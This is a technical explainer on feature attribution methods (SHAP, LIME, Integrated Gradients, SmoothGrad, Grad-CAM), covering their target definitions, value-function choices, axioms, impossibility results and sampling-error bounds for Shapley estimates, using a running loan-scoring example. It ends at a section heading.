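# Convergence guarantees for feature attribution methods, and how to compare them with SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM

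## Attribution methods and the meanings of convergence

A feature attribution method explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a score, called its attribution, for its contribution to that prediction. The best-known methods are SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which work for any kind of model, and Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping), which works for convolutional networks, long the standard models for images.

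Most reported attribution scores are estimates, because the software draws a finite number of random samples or replaces an integral with a finite sum. A convergence guarantee bounds how far these estimates can be from the target, meaning the exact values the method would return with unlimited samples, steps or data. Target formulas differ a good deal between methods, so reading or proving a guarantee starts with the formula.

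### The model, the input and the baseline input

Let f be a model that takes an input x with d features and returns one number, such as a price, a probability or the score of one class. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a vector φ = (φ₁, …, φ_d), where φᵢ is the contribution of feature i to f(x) relative to a baseline input x′. The baseline represents absent features, and for an image network it is often an all-black image.

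A small tabular example is enough for most purposes. Suppose a lender scores applicants on income and years in their current job, both scaled to between 0 and 1, and the model multiplies the two: f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂. The applicant is x = (1, 1) and the baseline input is x′ = (0, 0), so the attributions have to account for a rise in output from 0 to 1. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the same function to show how two attributions can disagree without either being wrong.

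*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) divides a black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels into four patches, called superpixels, and treats each patch as one feature. Blacking out patches 1 and 4 leaves the coalition S = {2, 3}, the set of features that are present. The value function v(S) is the model's output for that coalition. Four features give 16 possible coalitions, while twenty give more than a million. In the loan example, v is 0 for no features or either feature alone, and 1 for both.

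Many methods aim at completeness, which means that the attributions sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline input:

φ₁ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′)

Writers on Shapley values call completeness "efficiency", and the SHAP papers call it "local accuracy". *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says completeness gives meaning to a score's size and sign, so a score of 0.2 accounts for 0.2 of the difference in output. But completeness does not determine how that difference is split among the features. For the loan applicant, (1/2, 1/2) and (5, −4) are both complete.

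### What each method computes

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. For a model it is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

with the sum running over every coalition S that lacks feature i. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i joins S. The first is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i when the features arrive one at a time in random order. So the Shapley value is the average change that a feature makes on arrival. The loan example has two possible orders, and whichever feature comes second brings the whole 1, so each gets 1/2.

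SHAP is the Shapley value with a particular v. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define v(S) as the model's expected output given the features in S, though software often substitutes a version that is easier to compute and can give different scores. The original SHAP paper prints the formula with weights that belong to other coalitions. Van Batenburg shows a case with three features, one of them missing, where the printed formula gives a total of 1 but the model's output is 2. *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values* (Chen, Seshadri and colleagues, 2025) gives the correct formula.

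With many features the software has to estimate the sum. It can draw random orders and average the changes. Or it can use KernelSHAP, which rests on the fact that the Shapley values also solve a regression: approximate v(S) − v(∅) by the sum of the scores of the features in S, require completeness, and give each coalition of size s the weight

(d − 1) / [ C(d, s) × s × (d − s) ],

where C(d, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. A fit to all coalitions returns the Shapley values exactly. KernelSHAP fits a random selection of them.

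LIME is a weighted linear fit too, with weights of another kind. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, switch off random words or superpixels, run the model on each altered input z, and look for the linear function g of the on/off pattern z′ that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

D is a distance, so altered inputs close to x count for more, and the kernel width σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω limits the complexity of g, in the original version of LIME by capping the number of features it may use. The coefficients of g are the attributions. For the loan applicant, a fit to all four coalitions with an intercept and no cap gives each feature 1/(1 + a), where a = exp(−1/σ²) is the weight of a coalition with one feature switched off. A very wide kernel gives each feature about 1/2, and a very narrow one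 gives each about 1. Both are correct LIME answers because the user's choice of σ determines the target.

The simplest attribution is the gradient, φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ at x, which is the rate at which the output changes when feature i changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, justify it by treating the network as roughly linear near x, with the gradient as its coefficients, and they take absolute values to draw the map. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the network. The loan applicant's gradient is (1, 1), which adds up to 2, so the gradient is not complete. It can also be 0 for a feature that affects the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At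 x = 2 the gradient is 0, although the output is 1 higher than at the baseline input of 0.

Their own method, Integrated Gradients (IG), averages the gradient along the straight line from x′ to x:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

In the flat example, the gradient is 1 along half of the line and 0 along the other half, so IG gives 2 × 1/2 = 1, as completeness requires. The loan applicant gets (1/2, 1/2). If the baseline is instead (1, 0), an applicant with the same income who has just started a job, IG gives (0, 1). In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over k points on the line, and the same team found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral.

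SmoothGrad averages as well, but over random noise around x. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, observed that the gradient of an image network can jump about between images that look identical, and proposed

φᵢ = (1/m) Σⱼ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x + ηⱼ),

where η₁ to η_m are independent draws of Gaussian noise. The noise level is also written σ and has nothing to do with LIME's kernel width. They saw little change in the pictures beyond m = 50, which is a judgement by eye and says little about the numerical error. Sarpong and Commey print the formula with absolute values inside the average. That version has a different target, because gradients of opposite sign cancel in the original and pile up in theirs.

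Grad-CAM scores regions of an image. A convolutional network turns the image into a stack of small grids, the feature maps or channels, and Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, work with the last such stack. Write Aʲ(p) for the value of channel j at position p, and Z for the number of positions. Then

αⱼ = (1/Z) Σₚ ∂f/∂Aʲ(p) and L(p) = ReLU( Σⱼ αⱼ Aʲ(p) ).

The first formula averages the gradient of the class score over each channel. The second sums the channels, weighted by those averages, and sets negative totals to zero. The resulting map is coarse, 14 by 14 in the networks the team describes, and the software enlarges it to fit the image. But *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains that the late channels tend to carry more information about the class than the gradients of single pixels do. Grad-CAM uses no baseline input and does not satisfy completeness,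 and the averaging step can make the map misrepresent what the network computed.

### Four sources of error

Scores can go wrong in four ways, and extra computing at explanation time mends only the first two.

Sampling error comes from using finitely many random draws. Running the method twice with different random seeds reveals it, because the scores differ. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this kind of uncertainty in LIME and warns users against overlooking it.

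Quadrature error comes from replacing an integral with a finite sum. With a fixed set of points, every run gives the same result, so one has to change the number of steps, rather than repeat the calculation, to detect the error.

A third error comes from training on finite data. It matters when someone reads the scores as facts about borrowers in general, or about the model that a larger dataset would have produced, because f is then itself an estimate. It is irrelevant to why this particular model gave a certain output. Finite data can introduce error into SHAP in a second way, because the values that replace absent features in v often come from a sample.

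Last, the value a method converges to may not answer the user's question. A lender who wants to know why this applicant scored higher than someone with the same income and a new job needs the baseline input (1, 0), which gives the attribution (0, 1). IG from (0, 0) with a million steps will return (1/2, 1/2) to many decimal places, but that explains the applicant's score relative to (0, 0) instead. This error is the hardest to measure. Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* that attributions have no ground truth and that no substitute for it is generally accepted as objective.

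| Method | Sampling error | Quadrature error | Error from finite data | Choices that fix the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Yes, unless an exact algorithm exists, as for tree models | No | Through f, and often through v | Value function |
| LIME | Yes | No | Through f | Kernel width, sampling scheme, way of switching features off, limit on complexity |
| Gradient | No | No | Through f | Signed or absolute values |
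| IG | Only with randomly drawn baseline inputs or path points | Yes | Through f | Baseline input, path |
| SmoothGrad | Yes | No | Through f | Noise level, signed or absolute values |
| Grad-CAM | No | No | Through f | Network layer |

The gradient and Grad-CAM involve no approximation beyond rounding. Grad-CAM (Selvaraju et al.) needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass, with no sample size to increase. A claim that Grad-CAM "converges" must therefore be about something other than shrinking approximation error, such as its behavior as the training data grows.

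Checking completeness can reveal some of these errors. Sundararajan and colleagues advise users of IG to add up the scores, compare the total with f(x) − f(x′), and use more steps if the two disagree. Agreement does not prove that each score is right, because errors in different features can cancel. The check cannot detect sampling errors in KernelSHAP, because the regression forces the total to be correct however few coalitions are sampled.

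### Reading ε, δ and a rate

Chen and colleagues state their guarantee for Shapley estimates in the standard form of a finite-sample bound:

P( ‖φ̂ − φ‖ < ε ) > 1 − δ

Here φ̂ is the estimate and φ is the target. The double bars denote the Euclidean length of the difference, which is never smaller than the error in any one feature. Suppose a model returns a probability, and ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. If the sample is as large as the bound requires, a run has a more than 99% chance of giving scores that are all within 0.05 of their targets.

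The probability refers to the random draws of the algorithm, with the model, the input and the baseline input held fixed. A bank that explains 10,000 decisions this way should therefore be prepared for up to 100 explanations outside the stated error. ε is in the units of the model's output, so an ε of 0.05 is too large to establish the order of two features whose scores differ by 0.02. It also matters whether a bound covers the whole vector or one feature at a time, because with 20 features and a separate δ of 0.01 for each, the chance that at least one score falls outside its bound can be as high as 0.2. Bounds on quadrature error with fixed points have no δ, because they always hold if f is as smooth as the bound assumes.

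Authors often give only a rate of convergence. Sarpong and Commey note that when software averages over m random orders of the features, the variance of a Shapley estimate falls in proportion to 1/m. The typical error therefore falls as 1/√m, so halving it takes four times as many samples (4,000 instead of 1,000, for example), and gaining one more correct decimal place takes a hundred times as many.

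Numerical integration can converge much faster. If the gradient changes smoothly along the path, rules that evaluate it at the midpoint of each step, or average its values at the two ends, have an error that falls as 1/k², where k is the number of steps. Halving the error then takes about 1.4 (√2) times as many steps, and gaining another decimal place takes about 3.2 times as many. For example, if a model multiplies three features, with x = (1, 1, 1) and a baseline input of zeros, the exact IG score is 1/3 for each feature. The midpoint rule is off by 0.00083 with 10 steps and by 0.00043 with 14.

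The sum in the original IG paper evaluates the gradient at the far end of each step, and in general its error falls only as 1/k. For the loan applicant, the exact score is 0.5, and the sum gives 0.55 with 10 steps and 0.525 with 20. Kinks in a ReLU network, where the gradient jumps, can also prevent the faster rate.

A rate also omits the constant factor. Errors of 50/√m and 0.5/√m have the same rate, but at m = 10,000 the first is 0.5 and the second is 0.005. A finite-sample bound is therefore more useful in practice than a statement about what happens as m grows.

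### Two meanings of "consistency"

In the SHAP literature, consistency is an axiom about two models and does not refer to samples or data. Lundberg and Lee require that if a feature adds at least as much to every coalition in a new model as it did in the old one, its score must not fall. Suppose the lender changes the formula to x₁x₂ + 0.1x₁. Income now adds 0.1 more to every coalition, and its Shapley value rises from 0.5 to 0.6. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) faults Saabas, an earlier method for tree models, for violating the axiom.

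An estimator is statistically consistent if, for a fixed target and every ε > 0, the probability of an error larger than ε goes to zero as the dataset grows. Consistency does not guarantee a rate of convergence or bound the error at any given sample size.

A method can have either property without the other. With a fixed kernel and no limit on complexity, LIME's coefficients converge to their own target as the number of samples grows, yet Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's usual settings violate local accuracy, the consistency axiom, or both. SHAP's exact scores satisfy the axiom, but estimates of those scores may not. If each estimate can be off by 0.1, the lender may well see income's score fall after the change of formula.

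Local accuracy, consistency and a zero score for missing features are not enough to single out the Shapley value, contrary to Lundberg and Lee's claim. Van Batenburg's counterexample is a method that removes the features in one fixed order and credits each with the resulting drop in output. It has all three properties, but it can give interchangeable features different scores. If the output is 0 with neither of two such features, 1 with either alone and 3 with both, the method gives them 2 and 1, while the Shapley value gives each 1.5. A proof that uses these properties to show that a method's target must be the Shapley value therefore also has to assume symmetry, the rule that interchangeable features get equal scores.

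## Deciding what the attribution should converge to

How useful a convergence proof is depends on what the estimate converges to. Software often replaces the value function in Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP with an easier one. If the two functions give a feature scores that differ by 0.4, an estimate that uses the easier one will converge to a score 0.4 away from the definition, no matter how many samples are added. The target therefore has to be chosen before proving convergence, and for Shapley values that means choosing the value function v.

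### Three value functions

Most models cannot run with some inputs missing, so v needs something to stand in for the absent features. Write x_S for the applicant's values of the features in S, X_S for the same features in a randomly drawn person, and X_R for that person's remaining features. There are three main choices:

- The marginal value function, v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)], draws the absent features from the whole population.
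- The conditional value function, v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S], draws them only from people who share the applicant's values in S.
- The causal value function, v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | do(X_S = x_S)], draws them from the population that would result if someone set the features in S to those values.

The do-operator comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality and represents setting a variable from outside instead of observing it. Fine weather is more likely when a barometer reads high, but pushing the needle up by hand doesn't change the weather.

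Some papers call the marginal version "interventional" because it amounts to intervening on the model's inputs, but *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses the word for the causal version. The formula shows which version a guarantee for "interventional SHAP" covers.

Another option is to take the features outside S from a single baseline input x′, so that v(S) = f(x_S, x′_R). Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) call the result Baseline Shapley in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. Its average over baseline inputs drawn at random from the data equals the marginal version.

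### One applicant, two sets of scores

Suppose the lender's model now uses income alone, so f(x) = x₁, and x₂ is again years in the current job. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The applicant has x = (1, 1). The model's average output is 0 and its output for her is 1, so the scores must sum to 1.

All three value functions give v = 0 with no features, 1 with income alone and 1 with both. They differ only in v({2}), the expected output when job tenure is the only feature present. If income joins first, income gets 1 and tenure gets 0. If tenure joins first, tenure gets v({2}) and income gets the rest. Tenure's score is the average over the two orders, v({2})/2.

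The marginal version draws income from the whole population, where it averages 0, so tenure gets an attribution of 0. The conditional version draws income only from people with a tenure of 1, where it averages 0.8, so tenure gets 0.4.

The causal answer depends on why the two features are correlated. If well-paid people stay in their jobs longer, setting someone's tenure to 1 doesn't change their income, and v({2}) is 0. If pay rises with seniority, the same intervention increases expected income to 0.8.

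| Value function | v({2}) | Income | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Causal, income affects tenure | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Causal, tenure affects income | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Causal, a hidden factor affects both | 0 | 1 | 0 |

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) derives the general form of this example for any linear model that ignores one of two features. It also considers an asymmetric variant that averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If tenure affects income, that variant gives tenure 0.8 and income 0.2, but it gives up the symmetry property.

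### The case for each

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the marginal version. They distinguish the applicant's real features from the numbers fed into the model. Changing one of those numbers does not change the others, however strongly income and tenure are correlated in real life, so intervening on the model's inputs gives exactly the marginal expectation. On this view, the conditional score of 0.4 is a mistake, because the model never reads tenure. Sundararajan and Najmi add a practical worry about fairness audits. A lender might remove a protected feature from the model and find that it still gets a sizeable conditional score. In a linear model of diabetes progression that ignored seven of its ten features, they found nonzero conditional scores for all seven.

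Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) defend the conditional version in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. In their view, v(S) should be the best guess at the model's output for someone who knows only the features in S, and the conditional expectation is the guess with the smallest expected squared error. The marginal version also combines values that never occur together, such as an applicant aged 20 with 30 years in the same job, and the model's output for such a person may be meaningless.

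However, the conditional distribution is seldom known and has to be estimated. The obvious method, which Sundararajan and Najmi examine, averages the model's output over the people in the training data who match the applicant exactly on the features in S. With continuous features this fails, because the only match is the applicant herself. In the example above, v({2}) then equals her own output of 1, and each feature gets a score of about 0.5. More data does not help, because exact matches remain just as rare. The estimate converges, but to neither (1, 0) nor (0.6, 0.4). Averaging over near matches avoids this, although Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear rule for how near a match should be.

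Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the application, and they tested both versions on two tasks. In the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict default on LendingClub loans. They ranked each applicant's features by score, set the top ones to their averages one at a time, and tracked the predicted log odds of default. The marginal ranking lowered the log odds much further. This was close to guaranteed, because in a linear model the marginal score of feature i is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is the feature's coefficient and μᵢ its average, and that is exactly how much the output falls when the feature is set to its average.

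Their second task was to learn about the world rather than about a model. They used real gene-expression data from leukemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. The conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal scores did, because they also credit genes that the model dropped. But this advantage depends partly on the type of model. An Elastic Net spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, so marginal scores spread the credit too.

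Chen and colleagues also interpret the fairness concern differently. They trained a model of five-year mortality without body mass index, and body mass index still received a conditional score because it correlates with the other features. Such a score can be useful evidence for an auditor who suspects that a lender's model uses stand-ins for a protected feature, but it does not show that the model uses the protected feature as an input.

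Heskes and colleagues argue for causal scores using a model that predicts bike rentals from temperature, which depends on the season. The marginal scores are the same for a 13-degree day in winter and a 13-degree day in fall, although the first is warm for the season and the second is cold. Marginal scores capture only a feature's direct effect on the output, and conditional scores do not distinguish causes from correlates. Causal scores can capture indirect effects and make that distinction, but they require a causal graph and further assumptions to estimate the effects from data.

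A bank that explains how its model used the numbers on an application form should use the marginal target. The conditional target suits a researcher who treats the model as a summary of the data. If an applicant asks how another year in her job would change her score, including the effect of the raise that comes with it, only the causal target fits.

### What the uniqueness theorems prove

Many papers avoid this choice by citing Lloyd Shapley's 1953 theorem that only one rule for turning v into scores has four properties: completeness, symmetry, linearity in v, and a score of zero for any feature that never changes v (the dummy property). *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) sketches a proof that uses simple value functions. Let u_T(S) be 1 if the coalition S contains every feature in T, and 0 otherwise. Features outside T never change u_T, so they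 get 0. Those inside T are interchangeable, so they split the total of 1 equally. Every value function with v(∅) = 0 is a weighted sum of such functions in exactly one way, so linearity determines its scores.

For the conditional version of the loan example, the sum is v = u₁ + 0.8u₂ − 0.8u₁₂, where the subscripts list the members of T. Income gets 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and tenure gets 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. The marginal version is v = u₁, which gives income 1 and tenure 0. Each result is the unique answer for its v, but the theorem doesn't determine which v to use. Van Batenburg's corrected theorem for SHAP likewise takes as given the function that turns each on/off pattern into a model input. Deng and colleagues describe uniqueness as strong theoretical support for the faithfulness of Shapley attributions, but that support depends on first justifying the value function.

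Tenure gets a conditional score of 0.4 without violating the dummy property, because adding tenure to the empty coalition changes v, even though changing tenure never changes f. Similarly, two features with equal values can get different scores even when f treats them the same. Suppose f = x₁ + x₂, with independent features that equal 2 with probabilities p and q and otherwise equal 1. At the input (2, 2), the scores are 1 − p and 1 − q, which differ unless p = q. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues reply that the feature further from its average has contributed more to the unusual output, so it should get a higher score.

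For IG, the choice of path plays a similar role. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan claimed that only methods that integrate the gradient along a path satisfy completeness, linearity, the dummy property and implementation invariance (models with identical outputs get identical scores). They also claimed that IG is the only symmetric method of this kind. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that the first claim is false when stated precisely. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan had borrowed a theorem from the economics of cost sharing, where functions never decrease and shares are never negative. Neural networks meet neither condition, so paths that double back are also possible.

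In the product model f = x₁x₂ from the previous section, such a path can give income a negative score even though the model's output never falls when income rises. Suppose the path starts at (0, 0), goes once around the square through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then continues through (1, 0) to (1, 1). Income's score falls by 1 between (1, 1) and (0, 1) and doesn't change elsewhere, while tenure's score rises by 1 each time the path goes from (1, 0) to (1, 1). The final scores are (−1, 2), which satisfy completeness.

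Lundstrom and colleagues repair the theorem by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which says that no score may be negative if moving features from the baseline input toward x never lowers the output. Every method that satisfies the enlarged list of axioms is an average over monotone paths, along which no feature moves back toward the baseline. Many methods still qualify, including Baseline Shapley, which averages over paths along the edges of the cube. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* singles out IG by considering only methods that use a single monotone path, and by requiring both symmetry and scores that do not depend on a feature's units or zero point.

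IG and Baseline Shapley can disagree even with the same baseline input. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example f = min(x₁, x₂) with x = (5, 1) and a baseline input of zeros. IG returns (0, 1), because the second feature is smaller all along the straight line from the baseline to x and so sets the minimum. Baseline Shapley returns (0.5, 0.5), because the minimum stays at 0 until both features are present. (The paper prints 2.5 and −1.5 for Baseline Shapley, which do not follow from its definition.) *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) instead integrates along a path that follows a causal graph. Its scores remain complete, but a feature that the model does not use can get credit for its effect on one that it does use.

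### What exact scores cannot reveal

An applicant may want to know whether a slightly higher income would raise her score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques et al., 2022) proves that, for a wide range of models, exact SHAP or IG values cannot reliably answer such questions.

Their main theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if f is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score that its own function would give it. Marginal SHAP has both properties, and so does IG when the model is smooth enough. The team expects a similar result for conditional SHAP but did not prove one. The theorem also needs two conditions:

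- Some of the baseline inputs must lie outside the window around x that the question is about.
- The model class must be rich enough to include functions with the local shape in question inside the window and straight pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

The question takes the form of a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that the output follows a certain rising curve while income stays within δ of its present value, and the alternative that it follows a certain falling one. The applicant sees only the attributions, then rejects the null hypothesis or keeps it, possibly with the help of a coin. Specificity is her chance of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is her chance of rejecting it when the alternative is true, each taken for the least favorable model. The theorem states that

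specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

A coin flip that ignores the attributions already reaches 1.

We can see why in a model with one feature. Let the applicant's income be 0.5 and the baseline 0. By completeness, income's score is f(0.5) − f(0). Suppose that for incomes x near 0.5, one model outputs x and another outputs 1 − x, and that both output 0.5 at an income of 0. Income then scores 0 in both models, although near 0.5 the first model's output rises with income and the second's falls. Changing the output at 0 gives any other score without changing either model's behavior near 0.5. With more features, the proof uses a model that is a sum of one-feature functions, and linearity reduces each score to this case.

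The theorem concerns the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found that attribution scores can fail on simple models and trained networks. For the models f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, they show that under a mild condition on the baseline inputs, any complete and linear score at x = 1 differs in sign from the slope 25% to 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and tested whether each network's scores could be used to tell which direction of change raises the output and which features the output is sensitive to. SHAP and IG were close to guessing in almost every test. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no better than guessing on images.

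One response is to restrict the model class. In a linear model, the marginal score is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), so anyone who knows xᵢ − μᵢ can recover the slope βᵢ. But only limiting how steep the model can be is not enough, because the counterexamples work even with gentle slopes.

The other reply is to test the model directly. For a small enough change, the gradient can distinguish a sensitive feature from an insensitive one without error. For larger changes, one can run the model at random values of the feature within the window and check whether the output changes. Suppose the slope never exceeds L and the output changes by ε somewhere in a window of width δ. The output must then differ from its starting value over a stretch of at least ε/L, so each random run detects the change with probability at least ε/(Lδ). With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that probability is 0.2, and 11 runs detect the change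 more than 91% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 for a sensitivity above 90%.

If the question is about small changes, a proof that SHAP estimates converge does not help the applicant. The gradient or a set of direct queries is a better target, even though neither sums to the difference in output.

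### Irrelevant features with large Shapley values

Other critics use a logical definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at the applicant's values guarantees the model's output, whatever the other features are. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, meaning one from which no feature can be dropped without losing that guarantee. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, found models for which exact Shapley values give an irrelevant feature a nonzero score or a relevant feature a score of zero, sometimes both for the same prediction.

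The conflict arises even in a model with two yes/no features. The model outputs 1 if income is high. If income is low, it outputs 2 for a long job tenure and −2 for a short one. All four combinations are equally common, and the applicant has a high income and a long tenure. Her income alone guarantees her output of 1, so income is relevant and tenure is not. The average output is 0.5, and v is 1 for income alone, 1.5 for tenure alone and 1 for both. Income adds 0.5 if it joins first and subtracts 0.5 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0, while tenure's is 0.5. The marginal and conditional Shapley values are the same here because the features are independent, and the causal values also match if neither feature affects the other.

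*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such cases exist among yes/no functions with any number of variables, and *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) constructs examples in which an irrelevant feature gets the largest absolute score. These existence proofs don't show how often such cases arise in models that people train in practice. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) points out that better estimation cannot remove them, because a tool that approximates a misleading quantity will also mislead.

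Defenders can reply that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers that the irrelevant features in these examples serve no purpose in any explanation, and that changing them cannot help anyone alter the prediction. In the example above, changing tenure never changes the applicant's output. But tenure's score of 0.5 correctly reflects how informative it is to someone who does not yet know her income, since learning that her tenure is long raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1.5. The counterexamples therefore leave the Shapley value intact as a way to divide the difference from the average among the features. They do show that two common readings are wrong, namely that a score of zero means a feature played no part and that the largest score marks the feature that decided the outcome.

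A user who wants a feature to score zero exactly when it is irrelevant can keep the Shapley formula and change the value function. Let v(S) be 1 if the features in S are sufficient and 0 otherwise. Adding a feature then changes v only when it completes a sufficient set. An irrelevant feature never does this, while every relevant feature does it for at least one coalition. In the example, income gets a score of 1 and tenure gets 0.

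## Bounding the sampling error of Shapley estimates

The value function v determines the Shapley values exactly. The remaining task is to estimate them without evaluating v for all 2ᵈ coalitions, and to bound the error. Evaluating v for one coalition takes one model run if v uses a single baseline input, but 100 runs if v averages over 100 people from the data, so the evaluation counts below can understate the computation required.

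### Permutation sampling

The simplest estimator draws m independent random orders of the d features and, for each feature, averages the change in v when it is added. Each order needs d − 1 new evaluations of v, because v(∅) and v(all) are the same every time.

The estimate is unbiased (its average over all possible runs equals the target) because the Shapley value is the average change over all orders. The changes along any one order add up to v(all) − v(∅), so the estimate is complete in every run, and a completeness check cannot detect sampling error here either.

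To bound that error, suppose v always lies between 0 and 1. The changes X₁, …, Xₘ credited to feature i are then independent, lie between −1 and 1, and have mean φᵢ. For any θ > 0:

1. Markov's inequality gives P(φ̂ᵢ − φᵢ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−θmε) × E[exp(θ Σⱼ(Xⱼ − φᵢ))].
2. Because the orders are independent, the expectation is a product of m equal factors, E[exp(θ(X₁ − φᵢ))].
3. Hoeffding's lemma says that each factor is at most exp(θ² × range² / 8). The range is 2, so this is exp(θ²/2).
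4. The probability is therefore at most exp(−θmε + mθ²/2). The best choice is θ = ε, which gives exp(−mε²/2).
5. Errors in the other direction double the bound, and covering all d features at once multiplies it by d.

The chance that any feature is off by ε or more is thus at most 2d × exp(−mε²/2). Setting this equal to δ gives

m ≥ (2/ε²) × ln(2d/δ).

With 20 features, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 800 × ln 800, or about 5,350 orders. These require about 100,000 evaluations, compared with 1,048,576 for the exact answer. With 30 features, sampling requires about 165,000 evaluations, while the exact answer requires over a billion.

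The bound covers the worst case, so the actual error is usually smaller. In the loan example f = x₁x₂, each change is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the standard error after 5,350 orders is 0.007. If adding a feature never lowers v, the changes lie between 0 and 1, and a quarter as many orders give the same guarantee.

Keeping the Euclidean length of the whole error vector below 0.05 is harder. By this argument, each of the 20 errors must stay below 0.05/√20, which takes 20 times as many orders. That is about two million evaluations, twice as many as the exact answer requires.

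### KernelSHAP as a regression

In permutation sampling, each value v(S) affects the scores of only two features, the one that has just arrived and the one that arrives next. KernelSHAP uses each value to learn about all the features. It looks for the scores that minimise

Σ w(S) × [ v(S) − v(∅) − Σᵢ∈S φᵢ ]²,

subject to completeness, where w(S) is the KernelSHAP weight given earlier for a coalition of size s. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full coalition, and Sarpong and Commey explain that KernelSHAP treats these two as exact constraints instead.

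To see why the solution is the Shapley value, set the derivative for each feature to zero and subtract feature j's equation from feature i's. The result is

φᵢ − φⱼ = Σ [ |T|! (d − |T| − 2)! / (d − 1)! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) ],

where the sum runs over coalitions T that contain neither feature. Subtracting the Shapley formula for j from the one for i gives the same expression. The regression scores and the Shapley values therefore have the same differences and the same total, so they are equal.

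In practice, KernelSHAP draws m coalitions with probability proportional to w(S) and fits only those, much as LIME fits a sample of altered inputs. The fit is unweighted because the sampling already accounts for w(S). A small sample can produce very inaccurate scores. In the loan example, v is 0 for either feature alone. If the only coalition drawn is {income}, the best fit gives income a score of 0 and job tenure a score of 1, instead of 1/2 each.

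The error is hard to analyse because of the form of the solution. Write each sampled coalition as a vector z of ones and zeros, let  be the average of zzᵀ, and let ĝ be the average of z × [v(z) − v(∅)]. The estimate is then

φ̂ = Â⁻¹ [ ĝ − **1** × (**1**ᵀÂ⁻¹ĝ − v(all) + v(∅)) / (**1**ᵀÂ⁻¹**1**) ],

where **1** is a vector of ones. As m grows,  and ĝ converge to their exact values A and g, so the estimate is statistically consistent. But both come from the same random draws, and the formula multiplies and divides them. The average of Â⁻¹ĝ over many runs is generally not A⁻¹g, and the usual results about averages give neither the bias nor the variance.

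### The unbiased version

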